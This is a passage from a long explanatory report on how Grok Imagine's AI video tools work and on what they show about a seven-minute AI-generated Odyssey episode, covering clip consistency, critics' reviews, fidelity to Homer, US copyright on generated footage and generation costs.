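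At that rate, all seven minutes of the *Odyssey* episode would come to 4.6 million tokens and about 21 trillion pairs. Splitting them into 28 separate fifteen-second clips reduces that to about 760 billion pairs, one twenty-eighth as many. The actual saving is somewhat smaller, because other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, and engineers can skip pairs that matter little. But with separate clips, nothing in one can influence the next unless the filmmaker carries it over.

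Many filmmakers extend a shot by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. Ethan He said that this sometimes works once, but that the picture deteriorates with repetition. Small errors in the last frame, perhaps a slightly smeared oar, carry into the next clip, which adds errors of its own. The model learned to continue real footage and had little training in correcting its own errors. A single frame also doesn't record how fast the ship was moving or what the captain sounded like, so voices can change from one clip to the next.

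The engineer recalled that Veo 3 used about a second of the previous clip instead of a single frame. This was only slightly better, and after several extensions, at around a minute, the picture still looked much worse than at the start.

Grok Imagine's own extension feature, which Ethan He helped build, takes account of all the earlier footage, including who has spoken and which objects have appeared. The company's documentation says that it continues a video "from its last frame". Both descriptions can be true if the new footage starts at the last frame and the model also uses the earlier ones. In May, the API accepted videos of up to fifteen seconds and added up to ten, so one extension could produce a continuous shot of at most 25 seconds, which would have been too long to extend again.

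Using all the earlier footage again takes a lot of computation, and much current research is about how much of it a model can discard. Ethan He described one method, FramePack, which keeps the most recent second in full and compresses older frames progressively more, so the total number of tokens stays fixed. Reference images are a cruder solution. If a character leaves in the first minute and returns in the fifth, the model needs a picture of the character but not the footage in between.

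A third approach leaves clips short and automates joining them. Grok Imagine's agent is a language model that plans a video and calls the generator as a tool. During the interview, the hosts asked a test version of the agent for a one-minute film. It generated clips, joined them with ordinary editing software, and delivered 36 seconds of video. Ethan He expected such agents to reach professional quality by the end of 2026.

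The fifteen-second limit rarely constrains a film like the *Odyssey*, because few film shots last that long. A director who wanted the camera to follow Odysseus from the hall to the harbour without a cut would need a longer shot. In an argument across a table, filmed as a series of close-ups, each shot fits easily within the limit, and the difficulty is making one close-up match the next.

### Two takes of the same ship

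The example prompt specifies the kind of ship, the sail, the time of day, the side from which the camera follows and the general nature of the sound. The model may not follow even these instructions. Video models count badly, so a prompt for "twenty men" may well produce fourteen, or a number that changes when a wave hides some of them.

The prompt also leaves open the colour of the hull, the rowers' clothes, the distance to the coast and whether anyone is standing at the stern. The model fills these gaps with whatever was common in its training data, which is a problem for a film that is supposed to be true to Homer. Pictures labelled "Greek galley" often show a trireme, a warship with three banks of oars that came into use centuries after the poem is set. Homer's ships are black, and the one that takes Telemachus to Pylos has twenty oarsmen. Someone has to know this and write "black hull,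 a single row of oars" into the prompt, or give the model a suitable picture.

Two takes made from the same prompt differ because they start from different noise, which for the eight-second clip above is about 11 million random numbers. Flow matching usually adds no more randomness after that, so the same noise, prompt and settings produce the same clip. But early predictions are so uncertain that a small difference in the noise can determine whether the ship appears on the left or right of the frame, and each later step builds on that placement. An autoregressive model's takes would vary too, since it normally picks each new piece partly at random.

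With a text prompt, Video 1.5 draws random noise at least twice, once for the still and once for the movement. Two takes from the same prompt might therefore show a dark ship near a cliff and a pale one on open sea. If the filmmaker supplies the still, the model skips the first draw. Both takes then begin with the same ship in the same light, but differ in how the waves break, how well the rowers keep time and when the oars creak. Some image and video generators also let users fix the noise by entering a number called a *seed*, but xAI's guide doesn't describe such a setting.

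By November, users could specify the last frame as well as the first, and up to four more stills in between, at intervals of a third of a second. That is eight frames at 24 frames a second, so the compressor may merge frames in groups of eight, though this is only a guess. A filmmaker could supply one picture of the galley approaching a headland and another of it passing, and the model would generate the movement between them. It isn't clear whether Walker and the studio could do this when they were working on the episode, as the July announcement doesn't mention it.

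Pinning can go wrong if the two pictures disagree. If the ship has ten oars in one and twelve in the other, the model has to get from one to the other within the clip, and two oars may grow out of the hull. Fixing more of the shot means more work preparing stills that agree, but fewer takes are wasted on a ship of the wrong kind. SpaceXAI assumes in its marketing that users will make repeated attempts. In January, xAI argued that quality was not enough "if latency and cost make iteration painful", where *latency* is the wait for each clip.

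## Keeping faces, voices and settings the same across shots

The episode needed at least 28 clips, but it has many more shots. If they averaged four seconds, its 420 seconds would contain 105 shots. In *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, on the Dutch-language site De FilmBlog, Alexander (2026) complained that the director apparently didn't know a shot may last longer than three seconds. If no shot does, there are at least 140, but Alexander probably didn't count them.

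On an ordinary film set, Odysseus looks the same in every shot because the same actor plays him and a script supervisor checks that his cloak hangs from the same shoulder. A video model generates a new face and cloak for every clip unless the filmmaker gives it a reference to follow.

Even a fairly reliable model would almost certainly produce some mismatched shots over a whole film. Suppose each of the 105 shots comes from its own clip, and each clip has a 95% chance of matching the rest in face, costume and setting. The chance that all 105 match is 0.95¹⁰⁵, or about 0.5%. If the filmmaker makes three takes of every shot, the chance that at least one take matches is 1 − 0.05³, or about 99.99% per shot, and the chance of a full set of matching shots rises to about 99%. The 95% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that takes go wrong independently, which often isn't true. For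 example, if the only portrait of Odysseus shows him from the front, all three takes of his profile may be wrong.

### Fixing the picture

Filmmakers have five main ways to make clips match. Grok Imagine offered four of them in October 2026, judging by xAI's announcements and documentation from May to November.

| Method | What the filmmaker supplies | Grok Imagine in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
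| Reference images | Pictures of people, places or objects, and a prompt | Up to seven pictures, at up to 720p |
| Image-to-video | A finished still, and a prompt | Yes, at up to 1080p |
| Extension | An existing clip, and a prompt | Yes, with the older model |
| Editing | An existing clip, and an instruction | Yes, with the older model, for clips of up to 8.7 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | A few dozen pictures of one character | No known public option |

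*Reference images* fix what something looks like but leave its position and actions up to the model. Many models turn each picture into tokens, the same small units that make up the clip, and compare the picture's tokens with the clip's as they remove the noise. SpaceXAI hasn't described its own method. The limit of seven pictures is easy to reach. In one scene that Alexander describes, Penelope gives Odysseus a wooden horse for their baby son. A filmmaker who used two pictures each of Odysseus, Penelope and the room, and one of the horse, would have none left for the baby.

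The model can copy too much from a portrait. If Odysseus frowns in it, he may frown in every clip, under the same light. The model can also mix up two bearded men in one scene and give one man's nose to the other. A single picture doesn't show the back of a head or the far side of a room, so the model has to invent them, perhaps differently each time. Filmmakers therefore often prepare a sheet showing a character from several sides. Telemachus needs at least two sheets, since he is a baby early in the episode and later a boy learning to fight.

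*Image-to-video* fixes more in advance, because the still sets the face, costume, room, light and camera position in the first frame, leaving open only what happens afterwards. Matthew Hazandras worked this way in 2025 on a nine-and-a-half-minute short that is unrelated to Musk's project despite its title. In *the odyssey*, he describes making all the stills in the image generator Midjourney and then animating them with Kling.

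With this method, the filmmaker does most of the matching before generating any video. A hundred shots may need nearly a hundred stills, but the filmmaker can lay them side by side and spot a wrong cloak at a glance. Each clip matches its still less closely as it goes on. If Penelope starts in profile and turns to the camera, the model has to fill in the half of her face that the still didn't show. Short shots reduce the problem because the editor can cut before she turns very far.

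*Extension* continues a clip from its end. It suits a single long shot, but it would be a poor way to build a whole film because the picture deteriorates when a filmmaker repeats it. Suppose each extension changes the face by a random amount of typical size σ. After *n* extensions, the typical total change is σ√*n*, so if the makers had built the episode as one chain of 28 clips, the last face would differ from the first by σ√27, or about 5.2σ. If they had instead made every clip from the same portrait, each face would differ from the portrait by about σ, and any two faces would differ by σ√2, or about 1.4σ, however far apart they came in the film. Real chains usually do worse because the changes aren't random. Skin tends to get smoother and colours stronger with each extension.

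*Editing* repairs a take that is already good. The filmmaker supplies the take and an instruction, such as "make the shield bronze", and the model should change the shield and keep the rest. This could have helped with the episode. Alexander noticed a bronze sword striking an iron shield, although the story is set in the Bronze Age, and a three-second shot fits easily within the 8.7-second limit. But because the model rebuilds the whole picture, it may also change things the instruction didn't mention, such as slightly altering a face. Someone then has to compare the two versions and choose the one with the less serious mistake.

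*Fine-tuning* trains the model on a character in advance, for example with a LoRA, so that it can draw him from angles and in moods that no single portrait shows. If all the training pictures show him in armour, though, the model may draw him in armour even in a dinner scene. Even without SpaceXAI's help, Walker and the studio could have fine-tuned a separate image model, used it to make the stills, and animated those with Grok Imagine. Nobody has reported that they did this.

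Filmmakers usually combine these methods. For a scene in the hall, they might generate portraits of the characters and a few views of the empty room, combine them into one still for each camera position, animate the stills, and edit the two or three clips with small errors.

### Fixing the voices

Voices drift between clips for the same reason faces do. Many voices fit the prompt "a deep British voice", and the model picks one anew for each clip. Audiences may notice a changed voice sooner than a changed face, because an editor can cut away from a face that looks wrong, but the voice usually has to continue until the line ends.

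Grok Imagine has accepted reference voices since the end of July. The filmmaker supplies a recording, and the model tries to match that voice in new lines. The recording mainly sets the timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable. A calm sample gives the model little information about how the speaker sounds when shouting, so the accent or apparent age may slip when the emotion changes. Background sound may also differ between clips, so a line spoken in a stone hall may have an echo that is missing from the reply.

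The surest way to keep a character's voice the same across clips is to add it separately, with one actor or one synthetic voice speaking all the lines. The credits of Hazandras's short list one person for the voice, another for the music and a company for the sound. The added voice still has to match the character's lip movements, unless another program redraws the mouth.

A third option is voice conversion, in which a program keeps the timing and melody of the generated line and changes only its timbre. Because the timing is unchanged, the lips still match the words, and editors can use the same target voice in every clip. The acting doesn't change either, so a flat reading stays flat, and most such programs also keep much of the accent.

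### How researchers measure it

To measure whether a face stays the same, researchers can use a face-recognition program, which turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers. If the lists for two shots are *a* and *b*, a common measure of their similarity is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the two lists multiplied number by number, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Averaging *s* over all pairs of shots that show Odysseus gives a score for his consistency.

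A high score can mislead in two ways. A model that pastes the same frowning portrait into every shot would score almost perfectly, but the film would be terrible. The score also doesn't show whether Odysseus looks different from everyone else. If pictures of Odysseus have an average similarity of 0.70 to each other and 0.65 to pictures of another soldier, Odysseus is fairly consistent, but viewers will still confuse the two men. The first number has to be much higher than the second for viewers to tell them apart.

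Two papers from late 2025 describe different attempts to build consistency into the model. *HoloCine* (Meng, Ouyang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generates all the shots of a scene together, up to about a minute of video, with each shot following its own part of the prompt. The model compares all the tokens within a shot with each other, but only a selection of tokens between shots, which keeps the computation manageable. The paper reports that characters and objects stayed recognisable when they left the picture and came back some shots later.

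*StoryMem* (Zhang, Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of generating one shot at a time but adds a memory. After each shot, the program stores a few informative, good-looking frames, which the model uses to make the next shot. The researchers needed only LoRA training to adapt an existing single-shot model. On ST-Bench, a set of multi-shot stories they put together, StoryMem's shots matched each other better than those from earlier methods, with no loss of picture quality. The researchers ran this test themselves, on videos of around a minute, about a seventh of the episode's length.

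A filmmaker using Grok Imagine can do by hand roughly what StoryMem does automatically, by saving a frame from a good take of the hall and using it as a reference image for the next shot. As with extension, small errors build up if every new reference comes from the latest clip, so it is safer to keep going back to the original portraits.

### What went wrong in the episode

The criticism most relevant to consistency across shots is that the characters look alike. Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, criticised the episode's "interchangeable faces". According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI版《奥德赛》首七分钟发布，外媒评价* (2026), TechCrunch's reviewer saw one bearded face after another shouting wooden lines. Alexander says that viewers who don't know Homer have to guess which bearded man in a brown tunic is which.

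The faces could look interchangeable even if the makers kept each one the same across shots. They may have designed several characters to look too similar, or let the model design them, and a request for a Bronze Age Greek warrior will probably produce much the same man each time. The characters are also hard to tell apart partly because only Odysseus is named in the script. Alexander lists many faults, but doesn't mention Odysseus's face changing from shot to shot. This is weak evidence that the makers used reference images or carefully matched stills, at least for him.

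The ships are also too similar. The lead picture of Vargas's article has the file name "Uniform-ships", and Alexander describes a row of ships like toy boats, moving forward while their oars stay still. The repetition is within a single shot, so the method of joining clips can't explain it. A model asked for a fleet may repeat one ship, and a reference image of one ship would make this more likely. Motionless oars are a common failure in image-to-video, where the model moves the camera and the water but leaves a complicated part of the still unchanged. However, Video 1.5 also makes a still first when it gets only text, so the oars don't show whether the makers gave it an image or only text.

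Alexander counted eighteen ships, though Odysseus has twelve in the story, and thought they looked Viking, with round shields along the rail and a snake at the bow. The Viking look is better evidence of the makers' choices, because one picture of a suitable ship, supplied with every prompt, would probably have prevented it. Either they supplied no such picture or they supplied a Viking-looking one, and either way somebody accepted the result.

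Critics also complained about how the characters and backgrounds looked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported ridicule of the "plastic character models", and GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy* called the AI actors uncanny. According to 环球网's Chinese-language article *马斯克分享AI版《奥德赛》首集，AI视频常见问题集中显现* (2026), Mashable criticized the unnaturally perfect teeth, hair that moves almost like water, strangely blurred skin, and backgrounds with something like texture pop-in. Texture pop-in is a video game term for surface detail that appears suddenly, for example on a distant wall as the player approaches.

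These faults can all occur within a single clip, so they are almost no evidence of how the makers matched one clip to another. Mashable attributed the blurred skin to the model's poor understanding of light and perspective. That may be right, but there are other possible causes. Retouched photographs in the training data would teach a model to make smooth skin and white teeth. Compression can remove pores. If the makers used reference images, they may also have had to enlarge 720p clips, and enlarging programs often smooth faces further.

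According to Alexander, the British accents change region from scene to scene. If one character's accent really changes, the model probably generated the voice anew with each clip, since a single actor or a fixed synthetic voice would be unlikely to do that by accident. But many of the faces look similar, so Alexander may have mistaken several characters with different accents for one. No other review of the episode is known to mention the changing accents.

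*WIRED* complained that facial movements didn't match the dialogue, according to 中国侨网's *“纯垃圾”“毫无品味”，马斯克的AI电影被喷爆了* (2026). The mismatch could mean that the makers replaced the voices afterwards, but it can also happen when the model generates sound and picture together. The makers may well have done both, replacing the generated voice only where it didn't work.

Alexander also noticed that much of the dialogue plays over the back of somebody's head, and called this a trick to avoid lip synchronisation. It would be effective, because with no mouth in view the editor can use any recording and has one fewer face to match across shots. But directors also film real actors over the shoulder, so these shots alone don't prove that Walker was hiding anything.

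*WIRED*'s complaint about muddled geography, which also comes from the Chinese report, is harder to interpret. It might mean that the positions of people and places are inconsistent between shots, which reference images do little to prevent, or that viewers can't tell where the story has moved to. 财联社's *马斯克的AI电影，首秀来了* (2026) paraphrases a commenter on X who thought the episode looked like many beautiful clips joined together without continuity. Differences in light or movement could cause that impression, and so could a script that jumps between years and places.

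### What held up

The landscapes were the most widely praised part. Hawking found them realistic, though some wide shots were weaker, and Vargas's summary also credited the generator for them. TechCrunch's reviewer thought some moments could pass for real actors on a real sea, and 中国侨网 reported that some viewers felt the same about some sailing shots. Alexander disagreed about at least one sailing shot, in which the sail blew left while the water ran right.

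Landscapes and seas are easier to keep consistent because viewers don't learn to recognise them individually. If a hill's outline changes slightly between shots, it can pass for another part of the coast, but a slight change to a character's nose makes him look like a different man. The weather may also have helped. Alexander, who expected Greek sun and white marble, compared the episode to a November day in Scandinavia. Overcast skies produce no sharp shadows, so the editor doesn't have to match the sun's direction between clips. The makers may have chosen the grey for that reason, or just because recent historical dramas look like that.

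Hawking noted with some sarcasm that everyone has the correct number of fingers, which AI video couldn't be relied on to get right a couple of years earlier. Either the model now draws hands reliably or the makers discarded the takes in which it didn't. It's impossible to tell how much each contributed without seeing the discarded takes.

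## Script, direction and editing

A filmmaker who asks Grok Imagine for a shot of Penelope sending Odysseus to war will get a room, a camera position and perhaps a line of dialogue. The tool does not check whether the scene comes too early or whether the audience has a reason to care if he leaves.

If the script says only "Penelope tells Odysseus he must go," somebody still has to choose her words and decide whose face the audience watches. Showing Odysseus in close-up while she speaks makes the scene about his reluctance, whereas showing Penelope makes it about what she will lose. If the editor cuts on her last word, the matter seems settled, but two more seconds of silence might suggest that she hopes he'll refuse.

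Users can put many of these choices into a prompt. IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* describes an early tester who shared separate instructions for the action, camera movement and scene in a fifteen-second clip of a futuristic soldier. The software fills in whatever the user leaves out. ZenML's *Building Production Video Generation and World Models at Scale* lists prompt rewriting by language models among the techniques Grok Imagine's developers use, so a camera move that nobody requested may come from a language model rather than the video model.

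Filmmakers can also leave larger decisions to AI. A chatbot can write a script, and Grok Imagine's agent can plan a sequence of clips. Nobody has said whether Walker and Wonder Studios used either, so a person or a program could have written any clumsy line in the episode.

The makers offered a breakdown if viewers wanted one, but without it the order of their work is also unknown. Filmmakers using these tools can generate missing shots after a rough cut, which is a big advantage over ordinary filming and makes missing footage a poor excuse for a weak scene. If an editor finds that a scene needs a shot of Penelope listening, the makers can generate one that afternoon, whereas a film crew may have taken the set down months ago.

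### The episode beside the poem

The reviews give no full running order, but their descriptions suggest roughly this sequence. A narrator explains the background to the war at length. Odysseus argues against going and slams a table. Il Post's *L'Odissea di Musk non convince nemmeno il suo chatbot* (2026) also mentions threats to his baby son Telemachus. Penelope calls her husband "my love" and tells him to do his duty. The warriors shout "vengeance!" and sail, and one of them, whom Hawking calls the obligatory overconfident joker, vomits over the side. Later, shots of Telemachus learning to fight alternate with shots of his father in battle, and Penelope begins to weave.

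Almost none of this happens in the main action of Homer's *Odyssey*, which starts about twenty years after Odysseus left home. Some of it appears in the poem as a memory, some comes from other Greek legends, and some seems to be new.

| In the episode | In Homer's *Odyssey* |
|---|---|
| A narrator explains the war | The gods discuss how to get Odysseus home, ten years after the war |
| Odysseus resists going | Agamemnon's ghost recalls that persuading him was hard (Book 24) |
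| Someone threatens Telemachus | No such scene, though other ancient sources tell the story |
| Penelope urges Odysseus to go | Penelope recalls his parting instructions to her (Book 18) |
| The warriors shout "vengeance!" | Odysseus takes revenge on the men courting his wife (Book 22) |
| A warrior is seasick | No counterpart |
| Telemachus learns to fight | Telemachus, now grown, complains that he has not learned to fight (Book 2) |
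| Penelope begins to weave | Penelope weaves a shroud to put off her suitors, years after the war (Book 2) |

In the best-known version of the threat to Telemachus, Odysseus pretends to be mad to avoid the Trojan War, and ploughs his land with a horse and an ox yoked together. Another Greek, Palamedes, lays the baby Telemachus in front of the plough. Odysseus turns aside, which proves he is sane, so he has to go to war. Il Post doesn't say whether the episode includes the plough.

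The scene with Penelope is further from Homer. In Book 18 she remembers Odysseus taking her by the wrist and warning her that he might not return. He told her to look after his parents and to marry again if he was still away when their son had grown a beard. She does not mention having encouraged him. Elsewhere she calls Troy "Evil-Ilium", a place she can't bear to name. She says this after twenty years alone and could have felt differently when she was younger, but the makers had to invent that younger Penelope.

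The filmmakers also chose to tell the story from the beginning. Homer keeps Odysseus out of sight for four books while Telemachus looks for news of a father he can't remember. Odysseus first appears in Book 5, weeping on the shore of the nymph Calypso's island. The Cyclops, the witch Circe and the Sirens come in Books 9 to 12, when he tells his hosts, the Phaeacians, about his travels. By then the audience knows what he wants and how long he has been away. The episode's chronological order is easier to follow, but it means the first seven minutes cover events before the journey that gives the poem its name.

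A short AI video of the Odyssey doesn't have to begin with the recruitment of Odysseus, and other people with AI tools started elsewhere. Nem Perez, who won X's contest, complained that Nolan had left out the Phaeacians and their princess Nausicaa, according to a post that Prada reproduced. Devendra Tak made a nine-minute short, *Odyssey: Returning Home*. CineDump's *Home, Memory, and Machine-Made Myth* describes it as a meditation rather than an adventure with gods and monsters, and likes its painterly images but finds that they become repetitive.

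Using a narrator is consistent with Homer, whose Odysseus narrates four books of the poem. But Odysseus tells his story to help persuade the Phaeacians to take him home, while the episode's narrator, judging by the reviews, serves only to inform the audience.

### How accurate is it?

Musk promised a film that was both "historically accurate" and "true to the art of Homer", but the two conflict, so the filmmakers have to choose which to follow. The legendary Trojan War belongs to the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, but the poem took shape about five centuries later and mixes the customs of several periods. Homer's heroes burn their dead, for example, whereas Bronze Age Greeks mostly buried theirs. When Odysseus blinds the Cyclops, Homer compares the hiss of the eye to the sound of a smith cooling an iron axe in water, a simile from the Iron Age.

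Costume is the easiest detail to check, because Homer describes what Odysseus wore on his way to Troy. In Book 19 he had a thick purple cloak, folded double, and a gold brooch showing a dog with a struggling fawn between its paws. His tunic shone like the skin of a dried onion. A filmmaker could have used this description almost unchanged as a prompt and had a reference image in a few minutes. Il Post reported medieval tunics and late Roman cloaks, and the Dutch critic Alexander saw men in brown. These clothes fit neither the Bronze Age nor the poem. Neither does the iron shield that Alexander noticed, since Homer's warriors carry shields of hide and bronze.

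The landscape is more defensible. A grey, green Ithaca without marble may be closer to Homer than the critics' idea of Greece, whether or not the makers chose it for that reason. Il Post wrote that it looked more like Scotland than Greece, and Alexander had expected sun and white marble. Homer's Ithaca is a rough island of goats, and Athena says in Book 13 that it always has rain and fresh dew. The real Ionian islands, which include Ithaca, are among the wetter parts of Greece, and white marble temples came centuries after the Bronze Age.

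The most common joke was that everybody speaks English. Ζώταλη (2026), in *«Σκέτη σαβούρα»*, reported this complaint for Greek readers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted a user on X who made it. The objection is weak because films about the ancient world nearly always use the audience's language. Greek dialogue would not have resolved the complaint either, since Homer's Greek combines several dialects and was never anyone's everyday speech, and a Bronze Age king would have spoken an older form. The modern phrasing that Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions is a fairer target, since a writer can avoid it in English.

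Most of these judgements come from journalists and people on X, not from classicists or archaeologists. TechCrunch's reviewer, Anthony Ha, admitted being unable to judge the historical accuracy, according to 凤凰网's *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026). Il Post reports that when a *Wired* journalist asked Grok whether the episode was accurate, the chatbot said it was not. That answer is poor evidence, because the chatbot and the video model do different jobs, and the chatbot's answers about a film can change with the wording of the question.

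Earlier *Odyssey* videos made with Grok had similar problems. Digital Camera World noticed what looked like foam earplugs on Odysseus in the short that Musk shared in July. In the poem, Odysseus blocks his crew's ears with wax but leaves his own open, and has himself tied to the mast so he can hear the Sirens' song. Prada objected to Roman armour and a three-eyed Cyclops in the contest winner. A Roman mosaic in Sicily does show the Cyclops with three eyes, but that doesn't fit Homer's plot, in which one stake is enough to blind him.

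Someone with a translation of the poem and a few museum photographs could have caught the costume errors before the makers generated any video, and fixing them didn't require better technology. Musk's complaints about Nolan were mostly about casting, and Il Post noted that all the characters in the episode are white. If SpaceXAI meant casting when it talked about accuracy, the makers may not have spent much time on costumes.

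### What the critics said about the writing

Ha had expected something worse and found the episode more impressive than other videos Musk had recently posted. In the review, Ha objected mostly to the storytelling. According to 凤凰网, Ha thought that the narrated backstory went on endlessly and that the bearded men who followed shouted lines stiff enough to make Nolan's dialogue sound like Shakespeare. Ha thought single shots could imitate reality, but the episode as a whole had no room to breathe, no momentum and nobody to care about. Nolan's film had held Ha's attention for almost three hours, but less than halfway through the episode, Ha was checking how much was left.

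Hawking complained that the episode alludes to a story without telling it. The shots are solemn and seem important, but they don't build on each other, so the result is more like a trailer or a video game introduction. GeekTyrant made the same comparison independently, and Il Post reports that *The A.V. Club* also thought it closer to a trailer than an episode.

A trailer can show Odysseus hitting a table without explaining his anger, because the full film will explain it, but an episode has to provide the explanation itself. In Book 20 of Homer's Odyssey, Odysseus has come home disguised as a beggar and hears the maids laughing on their way to the suitors' beds. He strikes his own chest and orders his heart to endure it, because losing his temper would give him away. The blow works because the audience knows what he is holding back, whereas the episode's Odysseus, judging by the reviews,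 is simply angry.

The episode had the material for a stronger scene, in which a man wants to stay at home and the people who want him to leave threaten his baby. Seven minutes would have been enough for this conflict if the makers had left out the voyage and the battle. Instead they covered at least half a dozen events, or about one a minute, even without counting the time taken by the narrator.

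Hawking also mocked the cutting between Telemachus practising at home and Odysseus fighting abroad as a device for a stupid audience. The device is obvious, but it is the episode's clearest example of editing that adds meaning. Together, the shots show that the boy is growing up without his father and that training is nothing like war, which neither shot shows alone. A video model asked for either shot would not have supplied the comparison, so a person, or a program planning the whole sequence, must have introduced it.

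Favourable reviewers mostly praised the images. GeekTyrant found some landscapes impressive and the ships convincing, and thought parts could pass for a Hollywood production. The site was also excited about what independent filmmakers with good ideas and little money might do with the same tool. According to Il Post, Erik Kain of *Forbes* found the individual images almost convincing until the characters began to move or speak, though his review was otherwise harsh. One X user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez saw "a lot of room for growth" and expected that growth to come. Even Hawking accepted that the footage showed how far AI video had advanced in a couple of years.

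This praise is compatible with the criticism because a reviewer who likes a picture of a ship is judging a few seconds of film, rather than the three and a half minutes judged by one who is bored at the halfway point.

### The tool or the director?

Vargas criticised the "robotic performances", the fault that most plausibly comes from Grok Imagine. An actor will understand a director who asks for a line again as if hiding fear, but if a filmmaker writes the same words in a prompt, the model may generate wide eyes and a trembling voice. Generating more takes helps only if one of them happens to contain the right performance.

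However, directors can replace the generated voices. *On This Day… 1776*, an AI series about the American Revolution, uses professional voice actors, according to Kotaku. Kotaku still hated the series, so human voices don't guarantee a good reception.

The stiff lines are a writing problem, though the tool may have encouraged them. At an ordinary 150 or so words a minute, a fifteen-second clip holds around 37 words and a four-second shot holds ten. With so little room, a writer may be tempted to give each character one complete, quotable statement per clip. Real arguments contain interruptions, half-finished sentences and people who pretend not to have heard. These are harder to generate because two characters must react to each other at the right moment. A writer could get round this by building the argument from several short clips and letting the editor create the interruptions.

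The lack of pauses is harder to blame on the software. A silent close-up of Odysseus looking at his sleeping son is one of the easiest shots for a video model to generate, since it has no speech to match and very little movement. It would also have addressed Ha's complaint that there was no reason to care. The long narration was a choice too. The makers may have used so much of it because a narrator is a convenient way to join clips that don't otherwise connect, but they could have cut the events that needed explaining.

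Responsibility for the hard cuts is mixed. One viewer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, thought they exposed the separate prompts, and other users complained of jarring transitions. If the light or the movement differs between two clips, the difference originates in the model. Editors have several ways to make it less noticeable:

- They can adjust the colours of both clips until they match.
- They can cut in the middle of a movement, such as Odysseus's arm coming down, because viewers follow the arm and pay less attention to the background.
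- They can start the sound of the next shot early, or run the same wind or crackling fire under both.
- They can put another shot between the two, perhaps of Penelope's hands, so the viewer never sees them side by side.

A dissolve, in which one picture fades into the next, would also soften the change, but in a conversation it usually looks as if time has passed. The makers may have used any of these methods and still left some joins visible. Without the original clips, nobody can tell how bad the mismatches were before editing.

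TechRadar's reviewer concluded that the episode was an argument for leaving filmmaking to people who care about telling stories. But the episode had a director and was made by a studio co-founded by a filmmaker, so it doesn't show what happens when nobody is in charge. Limited time, the client's wishes or the need to advertise Grok Imagine might explain the weak script just as well as a lack of care. A company selling a video generator has good reason to prefer ships, battles and warriors to seven minutes of a couple talking in a room.

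### Who counts as the author?

American copyright law makes a similar distinction between generating pictures and making a film from them. Copyright protects human expression, and in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current generators enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt conveys an idea, such as a Greek galley at dawn, and the system determines how to express it. The office based its conclusion partly on the fact that one prompt can produce many different results.

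Making a hundred takes doesn't change this. The office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, and it did not accept that choosing one output makes someone its author.

Human work before and after generation can qualify for copyright. If an artist's drawing of a ship remains recognisable in the output, the artist's copyright covers the recognisable parts. A person who creatively alters generated material can claim the alterations, and one who selects and arranges many pieces can claim the selection and arrangement. The office also said that a film as a whole can still have copyright when AI is used for some elements, such as special effects or background art.

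The courts have since confirmed the basic rule. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the only author of a picture, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler claimed no human author, the ruling did not settle how much human control is enough for copyright. That question is at issue in a lawsuit by the artist Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make one picture with Midjourney. He sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless he disclaimed the generated parts.

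The office acknowledged that its view of prompts could change if users gained enough control over the output. Grok Imagine's reference images and pinned stills give users more control, but they don't necessarily help a claim to authorship. If another AI model made the still, the filmmaker has fixed the shot in advance without drawing any of it.

The strongest copyright claim in the *Odyssey* episode would be to the script, provided that people wrote it. The order of the shots, the alternation between Telemachus and Odysseus, and the combination of pictures, narration and music are probably protected by copyright too, if a person made those decisions. A recording by a human narrator would have its own protection. A single generated view of the sea that was neither based on a human drawing nor changed afterwards probably has no copyright in the United States. Reposting the whole episode could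 therefore infringe copyright, but using only that view in another film might not, though X's terms of use could still forbid it.

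## Time, labour and cost

Even without a budget from the makers, the cost of generating the episode's video is fairly easy to estimate, because SpaceXAI publishes its per-second price for outside customers. The rest of the cost is mostly people's time, which is much harder to estimate.

The cost of generating the video is

*C* = *N* × *k* × *s* × *p*

where *N* is the number of shots, *k* the takes per shot, *s* the seconds per take and *p* the price per second. Customers pay for every take, including the ones they throw away. At $0.14 a second, an eight-second take costs $1.12, so 20 takes of Penelope's close-up would cost $22.40 even if the editor used only four seconds of one of them.

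### What a second of video cost

In late November, xAI listed Video 1.5 at $0.08 a second for 480p, $0.14 for 720p and $0.25 for 1080p. ChangeRadar's *xAI · Grok*, a log of AI companies' prices, showed the same 480p and 720p figures on 13 September, so those two prices very likely applied in October too. xAI's *grok-imagine-video* lists the older model at $0.05 a second for 480p and $0.07 for 720p.

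Still images add little to the cost. Generating one costs between $0.02 and $0.07, and each picture the filmmaker supplies to Video 1.5 costs a cent. Fixing a shot is also cheap. For example, changing an iron shield to bronze in a four-second shot would cost about 32 cents per attempt with the older model at 720p.

Grok Imagine was no longer especially cheap by the autumn. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, a minute of video from version 1.0 cost $4.20, compared with $12 from Google's Veo 3.1 and $30 from OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Video 1.5 doubled Grok's 720p price to $8.40 a minute. Google then cut the price of its cheaper video model by about 30%, to $0.07 a second at 720p (*Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, gen-ai.news, November 2026), which is half the price of Video 1.5.

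SpaceXAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and it may have let Walker and Wonder Studios use the generator for free. The formula therefore gives what an independent filmmaker would have paid for the same footage.

### How many takes a shot needs

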